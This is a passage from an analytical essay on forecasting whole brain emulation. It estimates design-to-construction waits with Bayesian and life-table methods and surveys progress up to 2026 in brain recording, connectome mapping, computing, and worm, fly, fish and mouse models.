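Edgeworth's carriage is a borderline case. A friend wrote in 1768 that Edgeworth had "nearly completed a Waggon drawn by Fire", but it didn't work, and it is unclear how far he got. Also, the 120-year figure measures the wait until cars were on sale. The first working example arrived within about two years, when the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot drove a steam vehicle in about 1770.

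With these corrections, the very long waits mostly disappear, because they start from something less than a design. This supports the commenter who doubted that anyone had taken hundreds of years to build something from a design. But few cases remain, and people chose them to win an argument.

### Why remembered cases mislead

People mostly remember designs that somebody eventually built, and few historians write about the ones that came to nothing. If we calculate the average wait only from machines that exist, we leave out designs that nobody has built yet, and the average comes out too short. But debaters looking for counterexamples tend to pick unusually long waits, so a list of anecdotes can make the typical wait look either too short or too long.

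Choosing the start date in hindsight causes as much trouble. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, the economist Enos (1962) tried to date nine processes for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol, and called his choice of starting points "quite arbitrary". The Burton process went into use in 1913, which was 24 years after a patent on heating oil under pressure but only three years after the decision to apply this to one particular part of the oil. Enos also gives the steam engine a wait of six years, counting from Newcomen's own idea in 1705, but the wait would be about 1,650 years if counted from Hero of Alexandria.

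The finished machine may also differ from the design. People reached the Moon 104 years after Verne proposed it, but after 161 years no one has built his space cannon, so whether his proposal has been achieved depends on which of the two is counted. Similarly, if a future team reproduced a person's memories and habits without scanning individual synapses, people would disagree about whether it had carried out the 2008 roadmap.

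Finally, many of the older waits took place before organised research. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), a study of US patents from 1856 to 1945, mentions a suggestion by Arora and colleagues that industrial research laboratories explain part of the fast growth in American productivity between 1920 and 1970. If so, a decade in Cayley's time produced much less technical progress than a decade does now.

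### How much a design should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what we would have to know to learn something from the existence of a design. Let "near" mean that someone emulates a human brain by 2100, and "distant" mean that it happens later or never. The evidence is that a detailed design exists today. In terms of odds, the rule is

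odds of near, given a design = earlier odds of near × (share of near technologies with a design ÷ share of distant technologies with a design)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. A detailed design is evidence for "near" only if near technologies have such designs more often than distant ones do. Showing that most successful technologies once had a design is not enough, because most unsuccessful ones might have had one too.

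Suppose a forecaster starts by giving "near" a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The table shows the result for two sets of invented numbers.

| | Distant technologies rarely have designs | Distant technologies often have designs |
|---|---|---|
| Near technologies with a design | 80% | 80% |
| Distant technologies with a design | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.33 |
| Chance of "near" before | 25% | 25% |
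| Chance of "near" after | 57% | 31% |

Nobody has counted how many distant technologies have detailed designs, partly because nobody knows which technologies are distant. But the share is probably fairly high, since exploratory engineers such as Drexler design machines that nobody can build yet. On Unenumerated, Szabo mentions the Dyson sphere, a proposed structure that would surround a star to collect its energy. The proposal is much less detailed than the emulation roadmap, but it shows that people will describe a machine long before anyone can build it.

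Some near technologies have no published design. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895, and doctors were using them within weeks. If half of near technologies had a detailed design beforehand, compared with 60% of distant ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.83 and the forecaster's estimate would fall from 25% to 22%. A detailed design would then be weak evidence that a technology is distant, because it would suggest that the technology is hard enough to need one.

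The kind of design matters more than whether there is one. An enabling blueprint would be strong evidence for "near", since hardly any distant technology has one. Emulation has no such blueprint, which should count against "near". Suppose that, among technologies with a conceptual design, 30% of the near ones also have a blueprint by this stage, but only 1% of the distant ones do. The lack of a blueprint then multiplies the odds of "near" by 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. The 57% in the table falls to 49%, and the 31% falls to 24%, which is slightly below the forecaster's starting estimate.

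People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Anyone who chose 25% after reading the roadmap has already taken it into account, so the roadmap's existence is no reason to raise the estimate again. This probably applies to most people with an opinion about emulation, since few formed it without knowing roughly how emulation was supposed to work.

### A survival calculation

Bayes' rule requires a starting estimate, and past waits between design and construction could supply one if we include the designs that nobody has built. Statisticians face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a medical trial. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, so the statisticians record that each one survived for *at least* so many years. A forecast can likewise include each unbuilt design as a wait of at least the number of years since it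 was proposed.

The list below has four finished waits and three unfinished ones, measured to 2026.

| Design | Start | First working example | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference engine | Babbage, 1822 | 1843 | 21 |
| Orbital rocket | Tsiolkovsky, 1897 | 1957 | 60 |
| Aeroplane | Cayley, 1799 | 1903 | 104 |
| Programmable computer | Babbage, 1837 | 1941 | 104 |
| Molecular assembler | Drexler's *Nanosystems*, 1992 | None | At least 34 |
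| Space elevator (a cable from the ground to orbit) | Jerome Pearson's technical paper, 1975 | None | At least 51 |
| Fusion power station | George Thomson and Moses Blackman's patent, 1946 | None | At least 80 |

The roadmap appeared in 2008, so emulation had waited 18 years by 2026. The comparison should therefore use only waits that also lasted at least 18 years, which all seven did. The year 2100 will be year 92 of emulation's wait. We can work out what share of the waits lasted that long by going through the list in order of length:

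1. At year 21, one of the seven waits ended, leaving 6/7 of them.
2. The assembler and the space elevator drop out at years 34 and 51, because we don't know what happens to them after that.
3. At year 60, one of the four remaining waits ended, leaving 3/4 of those.
4. No other wait on the list ended before year 92.

The estimated chance of still waiting in 2100 is

6/7 × 3/4 = 64%

so the chance of an emulation by then is 36%. If we dropped the three unbuilt designs, two of the four waits would have ended by year 92 and the answer would be 50%.

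If we count the computer's wait from the EDVAC report instead of from Babbage, it falls from 104 years to three. A forecaster in 2008 would then have calculated a 52% chance of emulation by 2100. By 2026 the figure falls to 44%, because emulation has already taken longer than the EDVAC did, so that case can't be used to estimate the remaining wait. If we count from Babbage, the 18 years between the two forecasts don't change the estimate, because every wait was longer than that.

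The estimate from this method, known as a life table, can change only at the exact lengths of past waits. A simpler alternative is to assume that each year of waiting has the same chance of success. With Babbage as the start, the waits for the seven designs total 454 years and four of the designs succeeded, a rate of about 0.9% a year. The table gives the chance of an emulation by 2100 under both methods.

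| Start for the computer | Unbuilt designs | Life table | Steady yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, 1837 | Included | 36% | 48% |
| Babbage, 1837 | Dropped | 50% | 64% |
| EDVAC report, 1945 | Included | 44% | 57% |
| EDVAC report, 1945 | Dropped | 67% | 79% |

These percentages are only an illustration, because the list is tiny and hand-picked. Adding the Dyson sphere, which Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960, would lower the first figure from 36% to 30%. If emulation's wait were counted from Hanson's 1994 paper, the life table would give the absurd result that an emulation is certain by 2098, only because nothing on the list is known to have taken longer than 104 years.

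The calculation also counts late designs and impossible ones alike as unfinished. The life table assumes that designs that drop out would have done as well as those that remain, which is too optimistic if no material can ever make a space elevator work. The list also doesn't record what kind of work remains, so a forecaster who knows about update rules has better evidence than the list can provide.

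Still, the exercise shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether unbuilt designs are counted. On the life table, dropping them raises the estimate by 14 or 23 percentage points, depending on the computer's start date. With them included, changing that start date raises it by only 8 points. People who argue from history usually discuss start dates at length but hardly mention unbuilt designs.

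### Studies of the wait from invention to use

Some researchers have collected waits more systematically. Enos listed 35 inventions from many industries, in addition to his oil processes, which took a little over 12 years on average. He measured from the earliest conception of a product "in substantially its commercial form" to its first sale or commercial use. The average wait for the 35 inventions was 13.6 years, but the median was 8, because a few waits were very long. The longest were 79 years for the fluorescent lamp, which Enos traced back to Becquerel, 56 for the gyrocompass, and 53 for a mechanical cotton picker.

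The waits in Enos's data do not follow a bell curve. He considered a simple theory that predicts one, in which an innovation consists of many independent steps, one after another, each taking a random amount of time. But a bell curve with the same average and spread as his data would put about a fifth of the waits below zero. Most products arrive fairly quickly and a few take decades, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

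The uneven spread affects forecasts for a technology that is already late. Only six of the 35 waits lasted more than 18 years, and those six averaged 44 years in total. If emulation's wait since 2008 were like those six, it would have an even chance of ending between 2035 and 2061 and would certainly end by 2087. This forecast is much more hopeful than the one from the hand-picked list.

But Enos's list contains no failures and few inventions old enough to have had a very long wait. Seventeen of the 35 date from 1919 or later, so their waits could not have exceeded 43 years when Enos published in 1962. All three waits of more than 50 years began before 1890. An equally slow invention from 1930 would still have been unfinished in 1962, so it would not have been on the list.

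Enos's starting point is also later than the one people use for emulation. The inventor of a safety razor or a ballpoint pen already knew more or less what the product would be. The emulation roadmap leaves much more open, so his figures are probably a better guide to how long emulation would take once researchers had settled its main uncertainties.

Later studies measured longer parts of the process. *Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) followed radical innovations from initial concept to mass market. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) did something similar for ways of producing and using energy. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977) reports a count of major chemical innovations of the twentieth century.

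| Study | What it covers | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | 35 products and processes | First sale or commercial use | Median 8 years, average 13.6 |
| Klein | 20 chemical innovations | Innovation | Under 10 years in fewer than half of cases |
| Golder and colleagues | 29 radical innovations | Mass market | Average of at least 50 years |
| Gross and colleagues | Energy technologies | Widespread use | 20 to almost 70 years |

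The end points explain part of the difference. A first sale can come decades before a mass market, and 76% of the firms that were first to sell one of Golder's innovations failed to launch it more widely. For emulation, the relevant event is the first working example, which would normally come before both. If emulation is otherwise like those innovations, the 50-year average therefore probably overestimates the wait for a first emulation.

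Golder and colleagues also found that a stage of development took longer when different firms led it at the beginning and at the end. This may matter for emulation, since neuroscientists, microscope builders and software engineers would probably have to take over from one another. The finding is only a correlation, though, and a difficult project may both take longer and make more firms give up.

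None of these studies found a typical wait of hundreds of years, which is some support for expecting emulation to take decades. But all of them sampled technologies that eventually arrived, so their results show how long successful technologies take and don't account for the chance that emulation will never arrive.

### Readiness levels in aerospace

Engineers who manage large projects have tried to measure the intermediate steps. NASA, for example, rates technologies by nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 2 they have formulated a concept, at level 3 they have shown that its critical function works, and at level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. At level 9, the system has worked on a real mission.

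*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) analysed the histories of 19 NASA aeronautical technologies. The median time from technology readiness level 1 to level 6 was 5.5 years, and the average was 8. The fastest technology took 1.5 years and the slowest, the tiltrotor, took 28. The tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swing forward to act as propellers, spent 22 of those years between levels 5 and 6, after engineers had tested its components in realistic conditions.

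Human emulation is at about level 2, because nobody has yet demonstrated its critical function, which is surely turning a scan into a faithful model. The NASA technologies took a median of 4.7 years to get from level 2 to level 6. Eighteen years have passed since the emulation roadmap, as long as the second-slowest of the 19 technologies took to make that progress. Emulation is clearly unlike the typical NASA projects, which had agency funding and mostly improved on existing aircraft.

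These figures leave out failures too, since the sample contains only technologies that reached level 6 or 9. Better records might not exist. *Technology Estimating* (Cole, Reeves and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 NASA presentation which found that the agency had no database for estimating such projects. Much of the information was in technologists' heads, in storage or lost. Records of abandoned projects were probably the most likely to be lost.

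Reaching level 6 doesn't guarantee success either. According to Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready For Prime Time?*, the industry treats level 6 as the point where product development can begin, but many advances have run into trouble when engineers tried to fit them into a complete system. An emulation could easily have the same problem.

More ambitious systems have taken longer. *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) traces GPS to researchers who tracked Sputnik by the changing pitch of its radio signal and realised that a satellite in a known orbit could reveal a position on the ground. Engineers had a concept about six years later and a full working system after 22.7 years. Ford's voice-controlled features took 16 years to go from early development to a car on sale. For the first ten, the company was waiting partly for faster processors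 and cheaper memory.

Crépin and colleagues also compared NASA's technologies with methods that the US Department of Energy developed for handling nuclear materials. The later steps took statistically similar amounts of time in both fields, which suggests some regularities carry over between branches of engineering. But both sets of projects relied on well-understood physics, so we can infer little from the result about a project that still needs major discoveries in biology.

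El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next, up to about level 5. After that, early speed did not predict how long the remaining steps would take. They suggest this may be because the work passes from researchers to the people who build working systems. If emulation followed the same pattern, rapid progress in brain mapping would be of little use in predicting how soon someone could assemble a complete emulation.

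Uncertainty also remained high until late in development. Until a technology reached level 5, the standard deviation of the time left to level 9 was more than ten years, although most of these projects were far simpler than an emulation. Past level 6, the standard deviation fell to 5.6 years.

Using the scale to predict a date has a more basic problem. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that a level records what engineers have achieved, not how hard the remaining work will be. A technology at level 6 may still need longer and more expensive work than one at level 2. Engineers have devised separate scales for the difficulty of the remaining steps, but to rate emulation on one, somebody would first have to estimate how hard it is to find the update rules.

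## How much of the design had been carried out by late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had got much further with scanning brains than with turning the scans into working models. In a September 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues divided the work slightly differently from the 2008 roadmap, into recording activity in living brains, mapping the brain's wiring, and building models from both. They found large gains in all three since 2008 but no finished emulation of any animal. In a May 2026 summary, the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, still called the worm and fly models basic.

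### Recording living brains

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch each spike. That is the standard Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the review, sets a stricter standard of 95%. The best recordings fall well short of both. The table shows some of the largest recordings.

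| Animal | Neurons in total | Neurons recorded at once | Measurements of each per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About 150 | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva, calcium indicator | 100,000 | More than 70,000 | 1 |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage indicator | 100,000 | 25,000–33,000 | Over 200 |
| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million | 2 |
| Human, during surgery | 86 billion | About 100 | 10,000 or more |

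Calcium indicators glow when a neuron is active, but most respond too slowly to separate rapid spikes. Voltage indicators follow the electrical signal itself but are much dimmer. The fast fish recording came from a single animal.

To compare recordings, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of measurements per second of each neuron, capped at 200. A complete recording of the fish larva would need 20 million measurements a second, and the voltage recording reached 5 to 6.6 million. A complete recording of a mouse would need 14 billion, 7,000 times the 2 million reached by the best recording so far. Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and another hundredfold increase would still leave mouse recordings with only a seventieth of the measurements needed. Microscopes also can't pick out individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres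 in a mouse's brain.

Small animals pose their own imaging problems. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and Schons reports that no algorithm can follow all the shapes the body twists into. In flies, the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen scatter light. One team surgically removed these tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each point in the image was about 10 micrometres deep, while the cell body of a typical fly neuron is only 2 to 6 micrometres across.

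These methods also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have sensors that can track only a few chemical messengers, such as dopamine and serotonin, in a living brain. The worm alone makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release to influence one another.

### Mapping the wiring

Mapping has advanced much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At those prices, mapping the whole worm cost about $5 million and mapping a fish larva costs about $10 million, although the larva has more than 300 times as many neurons.

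Most of the saving comes from software that traces neurons through the images. A project that mapped 22,000 neurons of a fly's brain in 2020 needed 50 to 100 person-years of human correction. FlyWire, which published a map of a complete female fly brain in 2024, needed 33 person-years for about 140,000 neurons, roughly a tenth as much work per neuron.

| Animal | What researchers had mapped by September 2025 |
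|---|---|
| Worm | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | One complete female brain, and one complete male brain with its nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | Images of several whole brains, with correction of the tracing still under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 1,700 neurons fully corrected |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, with 104 cells fully corrected |

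Mapping a mouse brain is the next big step. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and correcting the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The estimate assumed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and 500 petabytes of images. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

Those correction costs come to $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons gives a current cost of about $1,000 per rodent neuron, but that is probably for the large, heavily branched neurons that laboratories usually trace. About 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small.

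PATHFINDER, Google's proofreading system, could substantially reduce the cost of correction. It sped up proofreading 84-fold in tests on high-quality images. Dividing the Wellcome estimate for correction by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million, about the same as the imaging. If the system's speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour refers to an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, which would cost $74 million at $10 an hour. The two results are reasonably close, but both assume that the system works as well throughout the brain as it did in the test.

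Researchers are also starting to add the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, gave neurons in a mouse's hippocampus different combinations of 18 proteins. These combinations let software match parts of the same neuron across a gap and trace neurons eight times more accurately than with a single colour. Another team imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. A third method, LICONN, expands tissue about sixteenfold and shows the wiring and selected proteins in the same light-microscope image. All three methods have worked only on small samples.

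### Scaling the scan to a human brain

The estimates of 190,000 and 16,000 microscope-years for a human brain come from dividing the brain's volume by the volume of one voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel), and then by the number of voxels a microscope can image each second.

| Step | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy with faster optics |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume, 1,200 cm³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ nm³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ nm³ |
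| Volume of one voxel | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 nm³ | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 = 2,437 nm³ |
| Number of voxels | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Voxels per second | 200 million | 946 million |
| Seconds on one microscope | 6.0 × 10¹² | 5.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Years on one microscope | 190,000 | 16,500 |

The electron microscopy figure is based on the top of the range of rates Zanichelli and colleagues give, which existing machines can sustain. At the bottom of the range, 100 million voxels a second, the job would take 380,000 microscope-years. They also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which falls between the two.

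The expansion microscopy figure is more speculative because it takes its voxel size from one instrument and its speed from another, and nobody has yet combined the two. The voxel size comes from LICONN, which imaged only 17 million voxels a second. At that rate, a human brain would take about 920,000 microscope-years, far longer than with electron microscopes. The speed comes from ExA-SPIM, a microscope that can image a whole expanded mouse brain in a day but can't resolve enough detail to trace every neuron.

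ExA-SPIM resolves 250 × 250 × 750 nanometres in tissue expanded fourfold. With LICONN's sixteenfold expansion, the same lens would resolve about 63 × 63 × 188 nanometres, but LICONN achieved 20 × 20 × 50. To match that, the engineers need a sharper lens or greater expansion, without slowing the imaging. Neither looks impossible, since the engineers are designing a new lens and other groups have expanded tissue fortyfold. The calculation also covers only one colour, so imaging protein labels separately would add to the time.

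Checking a human connectome might take longer than imaging the brain. At PATHFINDER's speed, it would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million people working for a year. Mapping a human connectome therefore requires software that rarely needs human help, or protein barcodes that make most of the checking unnecessary.

Storage is less of a problem. At two bytes per voxel, the electron microscope images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's 16 zettabytes of storage in 2025. But researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, and the same compression would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes.

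### Running models as large as a brain

Computing is the part of the design closest to completion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, to run in real time. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of memory and has reached 1.74 exaflops. It could hold such a model but would run it at about a sixth of real-time speed. Some AI clusters are faster, at least at lower numerical precision.

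These machines would spend much of their time moving data. Peak processing speed has tripled about every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold over the same period. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Neurons constantly send signals to one another, so the speed of a brain model split across thousands of chips depends heavily on the connections between chips, which have improved the least. Schons attributes most of the slowness of Feng's 86-billion-neuron model to these chip connections.

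Feng's model shows that computers can run a network of that size, but it is much weaker evidence that the network resembles a human brain. The team worked from MRI data in cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing about 2 million neurons on average. They then adjusted synapse strengths until the simulated brain's blood-oxygen signals resembled those of a person looking at pictures. The signals matched well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, and the model also predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures fairly well. But 2 million neurons could be wired in countless different ways and still give the same average signal.

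An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, has a similar weakness. It ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer and reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes. One of its tests was whether certain neurons fired at a realistic rate. They fired 50 to 80 times a second, but rates observed in animals range from 20 to 100, so the test was easy to pass.

The Blue Brain Project built a biologically detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. The team had no connectome, so they placed synapses where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the density seen in real tissue. The model's activity resembled that of living rats. However, different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce the same activity, so even with this much detail, the resemblance doesn't show that the team found the right ones.

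### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is the longest-running test of whether a wiring diagram leads to a working model of an animal. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, which they assembled from electron microscope images of several worms. By 2026, researchers had built models that could crawl and approach food, but none reproduced everything a worm does.

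The first attempts to simulate the worm C. elegans had very little data beyond its wiring. A model of crawling appeared in 1991. In 2005 the Virtual C. elegans project simulated the worm's control of its muscles, using machine learning to guess electrical values that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, an open project started in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from the channels in its cell membranes to its behaviour.

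OpenWorm took its wiring and body shape from real worms. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated the others from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl. But in the model the team described in 2018, the neurons sent signals to the muscles and got no feedback from the body, and learning was still a goal.

BAAIWorm, published in 2024, closed that loop by having simulated neurons drive a soft body with 96 muscles while the surroundings affect the neurons in turn. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. When the researchers removed synapses or the direct electrical connections between neurons, the worm had trouble moving forward, so the network contributes to the behaviour.

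Much of that network is fitted, though. BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. The team checked five of them against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest according to their function. An optimisation program then set the properties of the synapses so that the correlations between neurons' activity would match those recorded in real worms. The program was not constrained by which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, so some synapses in the model may excite where the real ones inhibit.

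The fit was also approximate, with a mean squared error of 0.076 in the correlations, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model does not learn from experience and succeeds at only this one kind of movement. BAAIWorm is an advance on OpenWorm but still far from an emulation of a worm.

Simeon and colleagues left out the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated that predicting about two minutes (180 steps) would take 30 times as much data. In the terms used earlier, this is a simulation, because it matches the activity without using the connections that produce it.

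The most direct evidence about the wiring comes from Randi and colleagues, who activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread differently from predictions based on the connectome, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. A correct model of the synapses alone would therefore get some of the worm's activity wrong.

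The maps also vary from worm to worm. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, even between worms of the same age and sex. BAAIWorm and OpenWorm combine data from many animals, so neither is a model of any particular worm.

These results are only a partial guide to other brains. Most of the worm's neurons probably send graded signals rather than spikes, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signalling outside synapses. A wiring diagram might be much more useful for an animal whose neurons mostly spike.

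### The fruit fly

The best evidence for this so far comes from the fly. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu turned the FlyWire connectome into a model of about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The model made many correct predictions with very little fitting.

Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it crosses a threshold. If A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, a spike in neuron j has an effect on neuron i proportional to

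W × s<sub>j</sub> × A<sub>ij</sub>

Here s<sub>j</sub> is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of a single synapse. For example, if an inhibitory neuron forms 10 synapses onto another neuron, its effect on that neuron is −10W.

The connectome supplied the synapse counts, and software had predicted which chemical each neuron releases. The team gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies. They fitted only W, which has the same value throughout the brain. The team chose a value that made a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube reach about 80% of its maximum firing rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

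The researchers then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. The team had set that number using the feeding circuit, so the model's successes with grooming, which uses a different circuit, are better evidence that the wiring itself produced the correct predictions.

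The model is still far from a whole fly. Its neurons are silent until the researchers stimulate some of them, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no body, leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, and treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons. Its synapses never change strength, so it can't learn. The team tested only a few circuits, which biologists already understood fairly well. Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 review, so its favourable account of the model is not independent.

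A second model suggests that researchers can work out what neurons do from their wiring, without recording their activity. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from partial maps of the fly's visual system. They trained the network to detect movement in film clips, and let the training set each cell type's electrical properties and connection strengths. After training, many of the simulated neurons responded to the same things as their real counterparts, such as movement in a particular direction. When they altered the wiring, or swapped excitation and inhibition, the network performed much worse.

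This method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for. Detecting movement is an obvious task for part of a visual system, but nobody could list the tasks of every circuit in a fly, let alone in a person. Training also stops before the simulation runs, so this network doesn't learn from experience either.

A more direct approach would be to measure how strongly each neuron affects the others. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues propose using the connectome to test only the pairs that share a synapse, which make up about 0.01% of the total, or about 2 million pairs. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often untrue in the worm.

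### Putting the fly in a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented an embodied fly, a model of the fly's brain connected to a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu holds equity in the company. The demonstration attracted attention partly because a moving animal looks much more like an upload than a list of firing rates does. Six months later Mineault, a critic of such demonstrations, remarked that nobody has uploaded a fly.

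Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a connectome is controlling a body, because engineers can produce such movement without a connectome. In 2022 relatively simple controllers made NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 65 body segments, walk with a fly's normal gait, moving three legs at a time. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network to move another virtual fly, which copied the walking and flight of real flies, including their rapid turns.

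Researchers could test how much the wiring matters by scrambling the connections in the brain model while leaving the body and its movement controller unchanged. If the simulated fly still walked and groomed normally, that would indicate that the controller produces most of the behaviour. If the behaviour broke down in the same way as in real flies with damaged circuits, that would indicate that the connectome contributes much more.

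In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, which should make this kind of work easier. It covers about 166,000 neurons, roughly 33,000 of them in the ventral nerve cord, which does a similar job to our spinal cord. Earlier maps of the brain and the nerve cord came from different flies, so anyone modelling the whole route from eye to leg had to match up neurons from two individuals. The new map lets them follow that route through one animal. It still doesn't show how strong each synapse is or which receptors the synapse contains.

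### Fish and mice

Models of fish and mice cover smaller circuits or rely mostly on recordings. The table shows what went into five of them. None learns from experience after researchers finish fitting or training it.

| Model | What researchers measured | What they fitted | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish brainstem (2024) | Wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one larva | Very little, since synapse counts set the relative strengths | Predicts how strongly groups of neurons respond to eye position |
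| simZFish (2024) | Activity of 3,070 neurons in 12 larvae, and the swimming of 38 | A small network in which each unit represents many neurons | Holds its position in moving water, even as a physical robot |
| Zebrafish video model (2025) | Two hours of activity across one larva's brain | All the values in a neural network | Forecasts brain activity over short periods |
| Allen Institute mouse cortex (2020) | Cell types, cell densities and typical connections | Strengths of the connections | Responds to moving patterns much as real neurons do |
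| Mouse vision network (2025) | 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons | All the values in a neural network | Predicts responses to films it has not seen |

The brainstem model is the best test of the wiring. The researchers compared it with recordings from 20 other fish, and it correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each group of neurons. But it covers only about 2.4% of the brain and reproduces a fairly simple function, holding the eyes still after they move.

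The fish behind the video model may soon allow a better test. After recording its activity, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, they expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Anyone could then add the wiring to a model and see whether its forecasts improve. If they did, this would be good evidence that the wiring helps explain activity across a whole vertebrate brain. If they didn't, the most likely reasons would be that the model lacks information about the brain's chemistry or that the recordings, at one frame a second, are too slow.

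The Allen Institute's mouse model shows why one successful comparison isn't enough. It contains about 230,000 neurons, of which 52,000 have detailed branches and channels. Its firing rates agreed with recordings, and independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about connections. But a later study found that the model didn't reproduce a different electrical measurement. To correct this, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

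The mouse vision network predicts neural activity better when it is trained on data from several mice. The researchers trained a shared core on eight animals, then retrained only the outer parts for each new mouse. The network could be very useful for studying vision, but it contains no map of the mouse's connections, so we learn little from it about how to turn a scan into a model.

### Grading a model by its measurements

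These models are hard to rank because each uses different data. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick proposes grading them by their underlying measurements instead of their number of neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* calls this the "measurement-defined emulation scale". It grades models on how fine the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether researchers can update them as the brain changes. The scale gives roughly these results for three of the models above.

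| Model | Fineness | Coverage | Can researchers update it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly | Individual synapses | Nearly all the brain's wiring, but little of its chemistry or activity | No, because the scan destroyed the brain |
| BAAIWorm | Individual synapses, plus electrical recordings from five neurons | 136 of 302 neurons, with data from many worms | Not for a particular worm |
| Feng's human brain | Cubes 3 millimetres wide | The whole brain, but only as averages | Yes, by scanning the person again |

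Feng's model has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly, so it is easily the largest, but it is also the least detailed. The scale is useful because it shows this difference. Feng, who holds posts at Warwick and Fudan, himself says in the University of Warwick release that current models reproduce only "selected structural and functional features".

A good grade wouldn't show that a model works, because the scale describes what researchers put into the model. They could measure a brain very thoroughly and still use the wrong rules for its synapses. To find out whether the model works, they would have to compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's.

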